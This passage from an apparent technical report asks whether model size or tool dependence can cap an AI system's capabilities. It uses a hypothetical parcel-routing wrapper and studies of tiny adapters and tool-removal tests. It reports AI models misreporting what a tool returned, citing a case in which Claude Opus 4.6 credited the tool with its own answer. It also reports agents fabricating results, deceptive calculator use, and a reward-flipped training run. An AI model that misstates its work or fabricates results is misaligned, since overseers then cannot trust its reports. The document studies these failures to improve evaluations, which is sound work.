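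The reason small models improve matters less for setting a size limit than for judging progress in AI. If a small model improves because it trains ten times longer, a network of that size had room for the skill all along, and the older models held less than their weights allowed. The reason does matter for forecasts, because the model's size must eventually limit the gains from longer training.

The law also covers only some abilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that recall of rare facts at a given size has not measurably improved. Xiao and colleagues also examined pruned and distilled models, and only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the larger model it came from. They suspect that developers had not trained the others for long enough.

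### How long a safety margin would last

Suppose a developer finds the smallest model known to have a dangerous skill and sets a budget k times below it. If the size needed for the skill halves every T months, the smallest known model will reach the budget after

T × log2(k) months.

With a tenfold margin and a halving time of 3.5 months, this is 3.5 × 3.32, or about 12 months. Because the time grows only with the logarithm of the margin, a hundredfold margin lasts just twice as long:

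| Margin below the smallest known model | Halving every 3.5 months | Halving every 7 months | Halving every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.5 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 23 months | 40 months |
| 100 times | 23 months | 47 months | 80 months |

The first column extends the densing law to a single skill, but the law describes average scores on broad benchmarks. The size required for one skill can stay the same for years and then drop suddenly. For hard mazes, it fell from 27 million parameters to 7 million in about four months, and the smaller model scored higher. For multiplication, a new training method produced the skill in a five-year-old network design after ordinary training had failed to.

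Lower precision can also reduce the margin. If engineers can compress the smallest known model from 16 bits per parameter to 4 and keep the skill, the model needs only a quarter as many bits. They could make that reduction in an afternoon, whereas it would take seven months at the densing rate. A developer should therefore calculate the margin in bits and assume the lowest precision at which the skill survives.

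The wrapper will have the same skills a year later if nobody changes its weights. The margin runs out only for the claim that nobody could train a model of that size to have the skill.

The company's wrapper is already 14 times larger than the 7-million-parameter maze solver, so its size leaves no safety margin for route planning. A budget one-tenth the size of the maze solver would allow 700,000 parameters, which is probably too few for an assistant that has to understand customers. A size limit with a margin is more plausible for skills that only very large models have shown so far, but researchers have also had the least time to look for smaller models with those skills.

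### Thirteen extra parameters

It is natural to suppose that a very small adapter, trained on top of a frozen model, can add only a very small skill. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small an adapter could get. (Morris also led the measurements on random strings.) The usual LoRA method needs about 3 million parameters for a model with 8 billion. Their version, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

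W + UΣ(v1 P1 + v2 P2 + ...)V^T.

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the main directions in which it already acts on its input. The matrices P1, P2 and so on are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v1, v2 and so on, which set how strongly to apply each random change. All the layers can share these numbers.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. In reinforcement learning, the model tried each problem four times and received a reward for each correct answer. In supervised training, it learned to reproduce worked solutions. Before either kind of training, the model scored 76%.

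| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

An adapter with thirteen 16-bit parameters holds 208 bits, or 26 bytes, the same size as the instruction "Show your working in full." Both work because the model that receives them can already do most of the task. There is no more reason to think the adapter contains a method for solving word problems than to think the instruction does.

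In terms of program length, the 7.6 billion frozen parameters are part of the machine that runs the program. The 208 bits bound only the length of the instructions this machine needs to reach 91%. The skill itself could be larger, just as a short command typed into a computer can start a long program.

The paper's own results suggest that the model nearly had the skill before training. In a second set of experiments, which took its baselines from an earlier project, the same untrained model is listed at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised it only to 91.8%. Much of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore reflect how the testers prompted the model and scored its answers. Across six mathematics benchmarks, most of them much harder, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%. The 13 parameters,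 which take up 26 bytes, thus produced about two thirds of the improvement that full training did.

Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already stores the knowledge it needs, and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) suggested something similar in *Tina*, after using ordinary LoRA on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They think the adapter quickly teaches the model the format of good reasoning and leaves its knowledge largely intact. Their starting model had already learned to reason by distillation from a much larger one, so it too had little left to learn.

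Supervised training needed adapters 100 to 1,000 times larger to match training with rewards. Morris and colleagues argue that a worked solution contains many details that are irrelevant to getting the answer right, such as its exact wording, and that supervised training pushes the model to absorb them all. A reward carries at most one bit, but that bit is about whether the answer is correct. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the data, the rewards carry at most 90,000 bits in total, and the adapter can store only 208 bits.

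Training 13 parameters doesn't help most models of similar size, which suggests that those 13 numbers don't carry a skill by themselves. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, while one Qwen model gained about five points from a single parameter. One possible reason they mention is that Qwen saw similar problems in its original training.

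A follow-up by Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, *How Low Can You Go* (October 2026), tested this more widely, with ten models and 2,098 training runs. With four trained parameters or fewer, reinforcement learning improved Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. On a set of 500 competition problems, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gained 6.9 points with four trained parameters, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with an ordinary LoRA adapter of 81 million parameters.

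The follow-up also casts doubt on the original headline result. The Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, which Morris and colleagues had used, had little left to gain on the competition problems, where even an ordinary LoRA adapter improved it by 2.9 points. Morris and colleagues had reported a 10-point gain on the same kind of problems with 13 parameters. The two groups used different prompts and scoring, and Kulkarni and colleagues cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, about a third of what the earlier experiments allowed. If the adapter works partly by making solutions longer, the cut-off would hide some of its effect. Either way, the size of the gain depends heavily on the starting model and the test, and very little on the adapter's 26 bytes.

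With so few numbers to set, Kulkarni and colleagues could replace reinforcement learning with a search that proposes values, runs the model on a batch of problems, and uses the number of correct answers to choose the next values. With up to four trained parameters, the search matched or beat reinforcement learning overall, using about 30% of the training computation. It needs no more memory than running the model, so a single 24-gigabyte graphics card was enough for the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A developer who distributes a model that narrowly fails a test should expect users to be able to make up a small shortfall with modest computing resources.

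An adapter's size does limit how many new facts it can add. A 13-parameter adapter trained on the parcel company's secret 100-bit codes could hold at most two codes. To limit the finished system's skills by size, the company would also have to count all 7.6 billion frozen parameters, and a budget that large rules out very little.

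## Whether training with a tool makes a model depend on it

A model may have enough parameters for a skill and still never learn it. If a good planner handles every route request during training, the parcel company's wrapper gains little from learning to plan, and Drexler predicted in 2019 that such a system would not learn to. Researchers have since trained many models with databases, calculators and search engines, then switched the tools off to see what they could do alone. Some results fit Drexler's prediction and others contradict it, and a large drop in score is often weaker evidence of dependence than it seems.

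### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose the wrapper calls the planner for every route. Its developers might say that it depends on the planner, and they could mean any of three things:

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent dependence | No setting of the weights plans good routes alone | Prove a lower bound above the bit budget |
| Present dependence | The model plans badly alone now, but modest training would change that | Disable the planner and measure, then train without it and measure again |
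| Habitual use | The model plans well alone but calls the planner anyway | Disable the planner and give the model many attempts, with no training |

A certificate requires that the model will always depend on the tool, which experiments can refute but can't establish. That the model depends on it now is a weaker claim, though it may be enough for a company that guards its weights and never retrains them.

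*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) measured habitual tool use on mathematics problems. Each model answered every problem 1,024 times without tools, to get a good estimate of what it could do alone, and was then given tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls per problem even on problems it solved alone more than 90% of the time. It often made no calls on problems it nearly always got wrong.

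Reinforcement learning strengthened the habit when only correct answers earned a reward, and tool calls rose by 65% during training. When Zeng and colleagues also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by 67% for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 61% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Accuracy held steady, so most of the calls had been unnecessary. *AdaTIR* (2026) describes the same habit in models that work out the logic of a problem themselves but still send trivial arithmetic to a tool. So even if the logs show a planner call before every route, an inspector can't conclude that the wrapper needed the planner.

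*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) presents a mathematical model of agents and their tools. It defines competence as an agent's performance after the tool is removed, and reliance as the agent's tendency to hand a step over to the tool. These are separate quantities, so an agent can have a high level of both.

### A network that looks everything up

Houliston and colleagues, who proved how many parameters it takes to memorise a table, also proved that a network with a database needs very few. A transformer with at most eight layers can answer every question about any table of names, attributes and values. Its number of parameters grows at most with the square of the number of attributes, and the number of people in the table makes no difference. The network works in four steps:

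1. It identifies the attribute by matching the fixed wording around the name in the question.
2. It writes the opening of the database query for that attribute.
3. It copies the name from the question into the query, one token at a time.
4. When the database returns a value, it copies the name and the value into the answer.

None of these steps requires knowing anything about the person, so a single setting of the weights works for every table. A network that memorises the facts needs a different setting for each table. The proof assumes that questions follow fixed templates, that the database answers correctly, and that the text fits in the network's input. The number of facts is unlimited only in the sense that the network doesn't have to grow as facts are added.

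The theorem proves that such a network exists, but not that training will find it. It also doesn't rule out a network that both looks facts up and memorises them. To test what training produces, Houliston and colleagues trained small networks on the invented biographies, along with the database queries and the returned values. They then connected the networks to databases of new people. A network that has learned to look facts up should do just as well with a new database.

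When the training database held fewer than about 1,000 facts, the networks did worse on new databases than a program that gives the same answer to every question. They had memorised the training facts even though the database was always available. Above about 1,000 facts, accuracy on new databases rose sharply, and larger databases no longer required larger networks.

The networks could memorise facts because they had spare capacity. They had between 60,000 and 600,000 parameters, while networks trained without a database in the same study needed about 13,000 to memorise 1,000 facts. Houliston and colleagues say the networks switched to lookup because the variety of the facts eventually made a general rule easier to learn than a long list. A shortage of space doesn't explain the switch, since they mark a single threshold near 1,000 facts for all three network sizes, and by the same trend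 the largest had room for about 73,000. So the training data seem to determine whether a network with spare capacity also learns to use the tool.

The parcel database has 50 million rows, so the wrapper would probably learn to query it. But if the training examples cover only a few hundred pairs of depots, the wrapper could memorise those routes instead of learning to use the planner, and then send the planner bad input for a new pair. A wrapper that passes the test with new databases may still have many of the old facts in its weights, since the test measures only whether it can look things up.

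Houliston and colleagues also taught lookup to existing language models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Once the set of facts was large enough, the models learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps, and their behaviour on other text barely changed. The researchers count this as an advantage, and for most purposes it is, but it also means that learning to call a tool leaves a model's existing knowledge and skills almost untouched.

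### Hiding the answers during pre-training

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, introduced the limited-memory networks described earlier, which leave looked-up facts out of the training loss. Their title later changed from "Large Memory" to "Limited Memory", which describes the aim better. The loss is

L = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | all earlier tokens),

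where m_t is 0 if the token x_t belongs to a value returned by the database, and 1 otherwise. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, the training text contains a lookup of his birth date, the returned date, and then the same date again as part of the sentence. The network earns nothing for predicting the returned date. It does earn something for predicting the date in the sentence, but by then it can simply copy the date that it has just seen.

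To prepare the text, GPT-4o marked up the facts in 1,000 documents. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on these documents and used it to mark up a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens, which produced a database of 54.6 million entries. The networks had between 124 million and 382 million parameters. For comparison, the researchers trained networks of the same designs on the same text without lookups.

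*Co-LMLM* searches a Wikipedia database of about 240 million entries, using the network's internal state as the query instead of written words. To measure the knowledge stored in the networks themselves, the researchers blocked the marker that starts a lookup. The table compares the largest network from *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* with a 360-million-parameter network from *Co-LMLM*, both trained on Wikipedia. All scores are percentages.

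| Network and test | Database on | Database off | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Memory, T-REx | 58.1 | 38.5 | 52.0 |
| Limited Memory, FactScore | 31.9 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Co-LMLM, T-REx | 47.4 | 27.4 | 46.3 |
| Co-LMLM, FactScore | 34.2 | 18.7 | 10.0 |
| Co-LMLM, PopQA | 46.5 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| Co-LMLM, TriviaQA | 31.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

In T-REx, the model fills in the missing word in a factual statement. FactScore is the share of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. PopQA contains questions about obscure subjects, and TriviaQA contains general trivia.

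Both papers emphasise how far the scores fall when the database is off, which shows how much the database helps. Only a comparison with the ordinary network shows how much less the network has memorised. On T-REx, the Limited Memory network kept about three quarters of the ordinary network's score and Co-LMLM kept about 60%. These shares probably overstate how many facts remain, because the wording of a statement often makes the missing word easy to guess. On PopQA the difference is small, since ordinary networks of this size know few obscure facts.

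Oddly, the Co-LMLM network without its database scored almost nine points higher on FactScore than the ordinary network. FactScore measures only whether the claims in a biography are true, so a network that writes vaguer biographies can score higher without having stored more facts. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

Hiding the answers therefore reduced memorisation without eliminating it, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in the later version that some knowledge remains. One likely reason is that the annotating model misses some facts, leaving them in the ordinary text, where training rewards the network for memorising them. The method works better when nothing is missed, as in an experiment with invented authors. There, the network's error on the hidden values stayed high throughout training, whereas ordinary training quickly reduced it. After the researchers deleted some of these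 authors from the database, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about them from those of a model never trained on them.

The same loss has a different effect on a model that already knows the facts. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) used it to teach existing Qwen3 models to look facts up, then made every query return an error. The smallest model scored 16.4% on PopQA before this training, 78.6% with working lookup, and 17.7% when every query failed. The largest scored 27.3%, 80.6% and 27.2%. Both models still knew about as much as they had before the training, although the drops of 61 and 53 points could be mistaken for extreme dependence. Most developers add tools to a model that someone else has already trained, so their systems will usually resemble KARLA more than a network trained from scratch.

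Crespin and colleagues also replaced the database's facts about 400 subjects with facts about other subjects, so that Paris might have the population of London. A model with 4 billion parameters gave the altered answer to 96% of the questions. Changing a tool's output and checking whether the answer changes is a good way to establish that the tool determined the answer, but it doesn't show what the model could do without the tool.

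### Withdrawing the tool after reinforcement learning

The clearest support for Drexler's prediction comes from *ModalSearcher* (2026), an agent trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions by searching for text and images. It averaged 49.4 on four benchmarks with its tools and 14.4 without them, while the model it started from averaged 14.0 without tools. Training made the agent much better at searching and at combining what it found, but added almost nothing to what it could answer without tools.

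An experiment with the number puzzle Countdown went further and produced an outright loss of ability. In Countdown, the player combines several given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The experimenters took a model with half a billion parameters, trained it to imitate a larger model's solutions with a calculator, and then used reinforcement learning under three conditions:

| Calculator during reinforcement learning | Score with calculator | Score without calculator |
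|---|---|---|
| Always available | 54.3% | 3.6% |
| Gradually withdrawn | 48.8% | 36.8% |
| Never available | 48.4% | 36.8% |

Each row comes from one training run and a test of 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drop to 3.6% is far too large to be chance. The model that always had the calculator kept calling it after it was removed. About two thirds of its attempts contained calculator calls, and in one attempt it wrote 135 calls and never gave an answer.

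All three models had the same number of parameters, so size can't explain why only one of them collapsed. Constant access to the calculator wasn't enough by itself to cause a collapse. In another set of runs, the starting model had learned from examples that only weakly established the habit of calling the calculator. After reinforcement learning with the calculator always available, that model scored 59.9% with it and 57.9% without it.

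Training can thus make a model depend on a tool at present, even if the model has more than enough parameters to learn the skill. A developer might even cause this deliberately, by making the tool available throughout training and rewarding only correct answers. The collapsed model in the Countdown experiment wasn't retrained, so the result doesn't show how long such dependence would last.

### Answering from memory with a search engine at hand

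Rewarding correct answers doesn't always make a model use its tool. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes two versions of a search agent with identical accuracy. One answered from its search results, while the other answered from memory without searching. A reward based on accuracy doesn't favor either version.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found a less obvious version of this in six recent models built to use tools. The researchers first tested the models without tools on BrowseComp, a benchmark designed to require long web searches. With four attempts at each question, the best model, MiniMax M2.5, still answered 44.5% of them. When the models were then given a search tool, the key information in more than half of their queries first appeared in their own reasoning, not in anything they had retrieved. When a search found the supporting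 evidence, the models used it less than a third of the time.

These agents often guessed an answer and then searched for confirmation. Their logs would show a long series of searches before each answer, as an inspector would expect from an agent that depends on its search engine. *SOAR* (2026) tries to distinguish confirming a guess from depending on search by having a search agent list internal and external information separately and label which one its answer rests on. The label is the model's own account, so it needs checking against the retrieved text.

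*LiveBrowseComp* also provides 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the preceding 90 days. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of them. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although both sets of questions took people about the same effort. The parcel company could similarly test its wrapper on parcels that entered the system after training ended, whose locations the model can't have memorised.

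Some developers train models to search less because searching takes time and money. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes several methods. One, R1-Searcher++, rewrites facts that the agent has retrieved as if the agent had recalled them, then trains the agent on the rewritten text so that it needs fewer searches later. Another, IKEA, gives higher rewards for correct answers that took fewer searches.

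The same thing happens with tools other than text search. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) trained image generators that could search for reference material, and found that they could afterwards draw from memory some things that had previously required a search. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) moves even the list of available tools into the weights, because including it in every prompt is expensive. A wrapper that depends on its database at launch may depend on it much less after a year of this kind of training.

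### What a tool-removal test can show

A tool-removal test measures performance with the tool disabled. If the score falls, the tool was contributing to it, but the model itself may not have changed. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) makes the same point about people. Someone who does worse after losing an AI assistant may have lost only a useful resource, and none of their own ability. The test therefore needs a third score, from the same model before it trained with the tool or from a similar model that never did. This comparison shows that KARLA's 61-point drop involved no loss of knowledge, while there was a real loss in the Countdown experiment.

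The result also depends on how the testers disable the tool. Leaving a search tool on but removing the supporting documents can make a model seem to know less than it does. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models on the same benchmark with and without a search tool. They answered an average of 26.1% of the questions without the tool, but only 6.2% when they had a working tool and no supporting documents to find. MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models had the same weights in both conditions, so the useless search results must have kept them from giving answers they could otherwise give.

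Weak elicitation, a failure to draw out what a model can do, is a common cause of misleadingly low scores. A model that has always had a tool may keep calling it after it is gone, as the Countdown model kept calling its calculator. Testers should remove the tool from the instructions, block the calls, and tell the model to answer without it. They should also allow many attempts, since the collapsed Countdown model solved 3.6% of the problems with one attempt but 21% with eight. Training just 13 parameters has noticeably improved some models' mathematics scores, so a change of a few bytes may be enough to turn a poor result into a good one.

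For these reasons, the test should include further training without the tool. The best evidence comes from *SpatialCLI* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave an 8-billion-parameter model for images and text a set of specialist vision programs. These programs locate objects, trace their outlines, estimate distances and determine which way things face. On a test with six choices per question, the model originally scored 35.3% without the tools. A version trained only to use the tools scored 89.0% with them and 42.2% without. The usual reading of such a drop is that the model depends heavily on its tools.

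Zhou and colleagues then used the tools' outputs to train the model to answer without tools. They collected sessions in which the model had used the tools and answered correctly, had a language model rewrite each tool's output as a written observation, and combined the observations into a line of reasoning that led to the answer. They trained the model to produce this reasoning from the image alone, while it continued to practise using the tools. The resulting model scored 72.7% without tools and 91.3% with them. It also became better at reproducing the tools' outputs, which suggests that it had learned to do part of what the tools do, as well as learning the answers.

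The training method made a large difference. Reinforcement learning without tools brought the same starting model to only 52.7%, so a tester who stopped there would have missed 20 points of ability that a better method could produce. Model size made a small difference. After the full training, models with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters reached 76.3% and 75.0% without tools, only a few points above the 8-billion-parameter model. The experiment doesn't show how much a model with 100 million parameters could internalize.

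Transparent tools make this kind of training easier. A log of every request to the planner and every route it returned lets people check the planner's work, but it also provides ready-made examples for teaching the wrapper to plan. It is hard to keep a log that is useful for checking but not for training, so if the company wants the wrapper to remain dependent on the planner, it should treat its tool logs as carefully as the weights.

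If a model scores higher after further training, the training may have uncovered an ability or created one. For independent facts, testers can tell which happened by training the model to answer questions about half of the parcels without the database and then asking about the other half, a design that Allen-Zhu and Li used. The first half implies nothing about the rows in the second, so any correct answers beyond chance must come from what the weights already held. The design can still miss facts that the model saw in only one wording.

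The design doesn't work for skills, because practice on some maps teaches a model to plan on others. For a claim of permanent dependence, the distinction doesn't matter, since a good score refutes the claim either way. For a claim of present dependence, the developer should state how much training the model received without learning the skill, on what data and by what method. Others can check a claim such as "The wrapper still could not plan after training on a million solved routes" and try to refute it.

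A company that keeps training its wrapper would also have to keep repeating its measurements, because each update to the weights can change the results. *Search-G1* (2026) does this while training a search agent. At intervals during training, it separately measures whether the model can answer without any documents and how much its answer changes when someone deletes the evidence.

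## What a small model can still do to a sound tool

Suppose the parcel company has established that its wrapper cannot plan routes, that no further training would change that, and that the planner does exactly what its code should. The wrapper still turns a dispatcher's words into a query, supplies the goal, may choose among several results, and writes the answer that the dispatcher reads. If the tool stores data as well as returning it, the wrapper can also leave data there for a later call.

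These decisions take very few bits:

| Decision | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to avoid or prefer a marked road | 2 | 1 |
| Which of 1,024 acceptable routes to use | 1,024 | 10 |
| Which depot a request refers to | 20,000 | 14.3 |
| Which parcel to look up | 50 million | 25.6 |

The wrapper's 100 million parameters take up 1.6 billion bits. Any network large enough to understand a dispatcher is also large enough to get all four decisions wrong, so a tighter bit budget would not prevent those errors.

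### Queries that describe the wrong problem

Suppose a dispatcher asks for a route to Newport, and the wrapper picks the wrong one of Britain's several Newports. The planner then returns the cheapest route to that town. Such errors can be accidental, but training could also make them systematic. If the company rewarded the wrapper whenever the planner found a route, the wrapper might learn to leave out difficult conditions such as delivery deadlines, because a problem with fewer conditions is easier to solve.

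Researchers who connect language models to planners often run into this. Many planners read problems in PDDL, a formal language that describes the possible actions in one file and the starting situation and goal in another. *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for translating ordinary language into PDDL, separates translations that a planner cannot use from translations that it can solve but that describe the wrong problem. The second kind is more dangerous because the planner returns a valid plan and nothing appears to have failed.

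*Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) examined 27 errors from failed runs by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. About a third were errors in syntax or typing, and another third misdescribed what an action requires or does. The paper describes flaws in the file describing the situation and goal as dominant. These files included invented facts, left out earlier observations, or set goals that were empty or impossible. Bad goals caused most of the planner's crashes, which are easy to notice. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often a run succeeds at the wrong task.

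### One reversed sign

Reversing a goal takes one bit. Suppose a query to the company's planner has a field that marks low bridges as places to avoid or to prefer. Both values are valid, so if a wrapper set the wrong one, the planner would efficiently send tall lorries towards the bridges. If the wrapper instead put a minus sign in front of every road cost, the planner would probably reject the negative costs and return an error message.

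*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes the best-known case of a reversed goal, which occurred in an experiment at OpenAI. People judged which continuations of a story were most positive and happy. OpenAI trained a network to predict these judgements and used its predictions as the reward for tuning a separate language model. A penalty kept the tuned model close to the original so that it still wrote normal English.

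During one training run, a bug flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural language while it was optimized for the lowest ratings. Because the instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, the model learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop a run, as workers on Toyota's assembly line can.

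The reversed bit was in the training code, and the resulting weights may differ from the intended ones in millions of places. One bit measures only the change to a system that already contains everything else, including a detailed account of what people find bad and an effective way to optimise for it. A more careful account would have made the reversed result worse. The same is true of a planner, which works equally well towards a goal or its opposite.

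Smaller reversals are common in the data used to teach models their goals. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call reversed judgements "ubiquitous" in human feedback. *RLTHF* (2025) took a standard preference dataset and reversed the 25% of labels that its own reward model disagreed with. A model trained on the original labels beat its starting point in 51.0% of comparisons, and one trained on the altered labels did so in 55.7%, which suggests that many of the original labels were backwards. On a set of summaries, reversing 20% of the labels raised the figure only from 59.4% to 60.2%, which is too little to show much. If the company trained its wrapper on dispatchers' ratings of past routes, some of those ratings were probably backwards.

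### A thousand bits of preference

Now suppose the query is right, and the planner returns all 1,024 routes that cost within 1% of the cheapest, any of which the dispatcher would accept. The wrapper's choice among them carries 10 bits of preference, or 1,000 bits over 100 such calls. An inspector who checks the routes one at a time will find nothing wrong.

The rule behind those choices can be much shorter than 1,000 bits. Favouring routes that pass one particular depot takes about 14 bits to name the depot, plus a little for the rule itself. The wrapper could instead store a separate, arbitrary choice for every request. At 10 bits per request, its budget would cover 160 million requests.

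A preference like this could arise by accident, for example if the wrapper tends to pick whichever route comes first in the list. It could also come from training. If dispatchers approve familiar motorway routes more quickly, and the company rewards quick approval, the wrapper will learn to favour motorways. The extra cost can't exceed 1% per route, but the acceptability test doesn't cover everything that matters. It may leave out how many lorries pass a school or which drivers get home late. A consistent preference puts these burdens on the same people every day instead of spreading them around as random choices would.

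The 2019 experiment illustrates how much a small amount of selection can do. In the normal runs, the researchers let the model tuned for happy text drift 10 nats, or about 14 bits, from the original for each continuation of roughly a sentence. That is as much selection as keeping only one in 22,000 of the original model's continuations. In one example, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, and the officer smiles at them in all three random continuations from the tuned model.

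### Answers that misstate the result

The wrapper can still give a wrong answer after the tool returns a correct result. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied mathematical models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that can write and run code. In one example, the code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18 because its own reasoning had led to 18. In each of the 16 combinations of model and test they examined, at least 15% of the wrong answers came from ignoring a correct result.

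Code usually gives the right answer, so a model that accepts it will usually be right, and the cases where it refuses are concentrated among the errors. The 15% figure is therefore not the share of correct results that the models ignore. Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by measuring how confident the model had been in each word of its code. They told it to trust the result when confidence was high and to reconsider otherwise. Average scores rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points.

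A model can also give a false account of what the tool returned. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a test in which a tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model said the tool had returned 491. Researchers traced the computation inside the network and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result had outweighed the tool's. They found no sign that an intention to deceive had produced the number, although features associated with deception became active just afterwards. The user got the right answer but was wrongly told that it came from the tool, so anyone judging the tool by such answers would have missed its fault.

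In another case, training apparently taught a model to misuse a calculator that presumably worked correctly. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among deceptive behaviours that earlier research had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

Small models may fail to find the answer in what a tool returns. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave models text that always contained the answer. On questions they couldn't answer without the text, a model with 7 billion parameters got 14.6% right, and one with 360 million got none. The scoring accepted only exact matches, and more lenient scoring would raise the larger model's score to about 21%. Models of similar size did much better in a test, described below, where the tool returned a single value instead of passages of text. A wrapper with 100 million parameters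 is smaller than any of these models, so the company should have its database return one field at a time.

### Wrong results that the wrapper passes on

A sound tool can still return the wrong answer to a question. The database may hold an outdated location, or the wrapper may have entered the wrong parcel number and received an accurate row about another parcel. It would help if the wrapper could detect these errors.

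Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested this with 14 models. They replaced the answers in web search results with plausible wrong ones, put a false claim into document summaries written by a second language model, and changed the numbers that a code executor returned by up to a factor of two, sometimes reversing the sign as well. Then they counted how often the error reached the final answer:

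| Tool | All cases | Cases the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models warned the user in only 4.2% of the search and code answers that contained the error. In the code runs where they reported the wrong number, two Qwen models had mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time, and their reasoning usually contained the correct number. Larger models generally did better, but on a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each still adopted roughly half of the wrong answers.

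Six of the models also received the wrong numbers from the user instead of the code executor. They adopted 1.8% of these numbers, compared with 40.2% when the executor returned them. The conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call a tool, but the gap is so large that the source of a number probably matters a great deal.

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with single values, first asking each model 542 factual questions without a tool, then giving it a tool result that was either right or wrong. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters followed a correct result in 86 to 93% of the cases where their own answer had been wrong. When their own answer had been right and the tool's was wrong, they kept it in only 6.5 to 17.1% of cases. A model with 70 billion parameters kept it in 21%. Two people read 120 answers that repeated a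 wrong result and found none that mentioned the disagreement.

*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2026) found that the larger models it tested were about as likely to wrongly favour memory as to wrongly favour the tool. However, the paper interprets its measures inconsistently, and the models are older. *ToolGate* (2026) reports much less deference to the tool in a model that works with images. A wrong tool output overturned a correct judgement in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). The tool's errors seem to have arisen in ordinary use, which may make them easier to reject than errors researchers designed to be plausible.

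Agents report obvious tool failures more often than subtle ones. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an error message, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% overstates how often they detected the fault. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly from between 19% and 68% of tool faults, and in 6% to 26% of the runs they confidently gave a specific result that they had never obtained. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task on which one model invented its results without calling any tool, while GPT-5.5 correctly reported that the necessary tool was missing.

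When errors pass through several tools, the harm can outweigh the tools' benefit. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case in which the model knew the right identifier, but a search returned a wrong one, which a code tool then used to compute the final answer. According to *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents that benefit from a working tool can do worse with a persistently misleading one than with no feedback.

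Training a wrapper to reject wrong tool results helps, but it can also make the wrapper reject correct ones. After Varlamov and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of when to trust the tool, it kept its own correct answers 42 percentage points more often but followed correct tool results 28 points less often. Two of the other three models improved without this loss. Yang and colleagues got a smaller improvement without training, by instructing models to check conflicting results with further tool calls. For code, the share of wrong results that models adopted fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tool was right.

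### Why a small wrapper can do great harm

The amount of harm a small model can do depends mainly on what the tool can do. If the wrapper reverses the bit that marks low bridges, it endangers every van the planner directs, whether that is one van or five thousand, and the wrapper is the same size in both cases. Houliston and colleagues proved that a small network with a database can recall any number of facts, and a tool can increase the harm a small model does in the same way.

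The database command "DELETE FROM parcels" has 19 characters, or 152 bits, but it would erase 50 million rows holding 5 billion bits of information if the database accepted it from the wrapper. The weights need to contain only the command, since the database software already contains everything required to carry it out.

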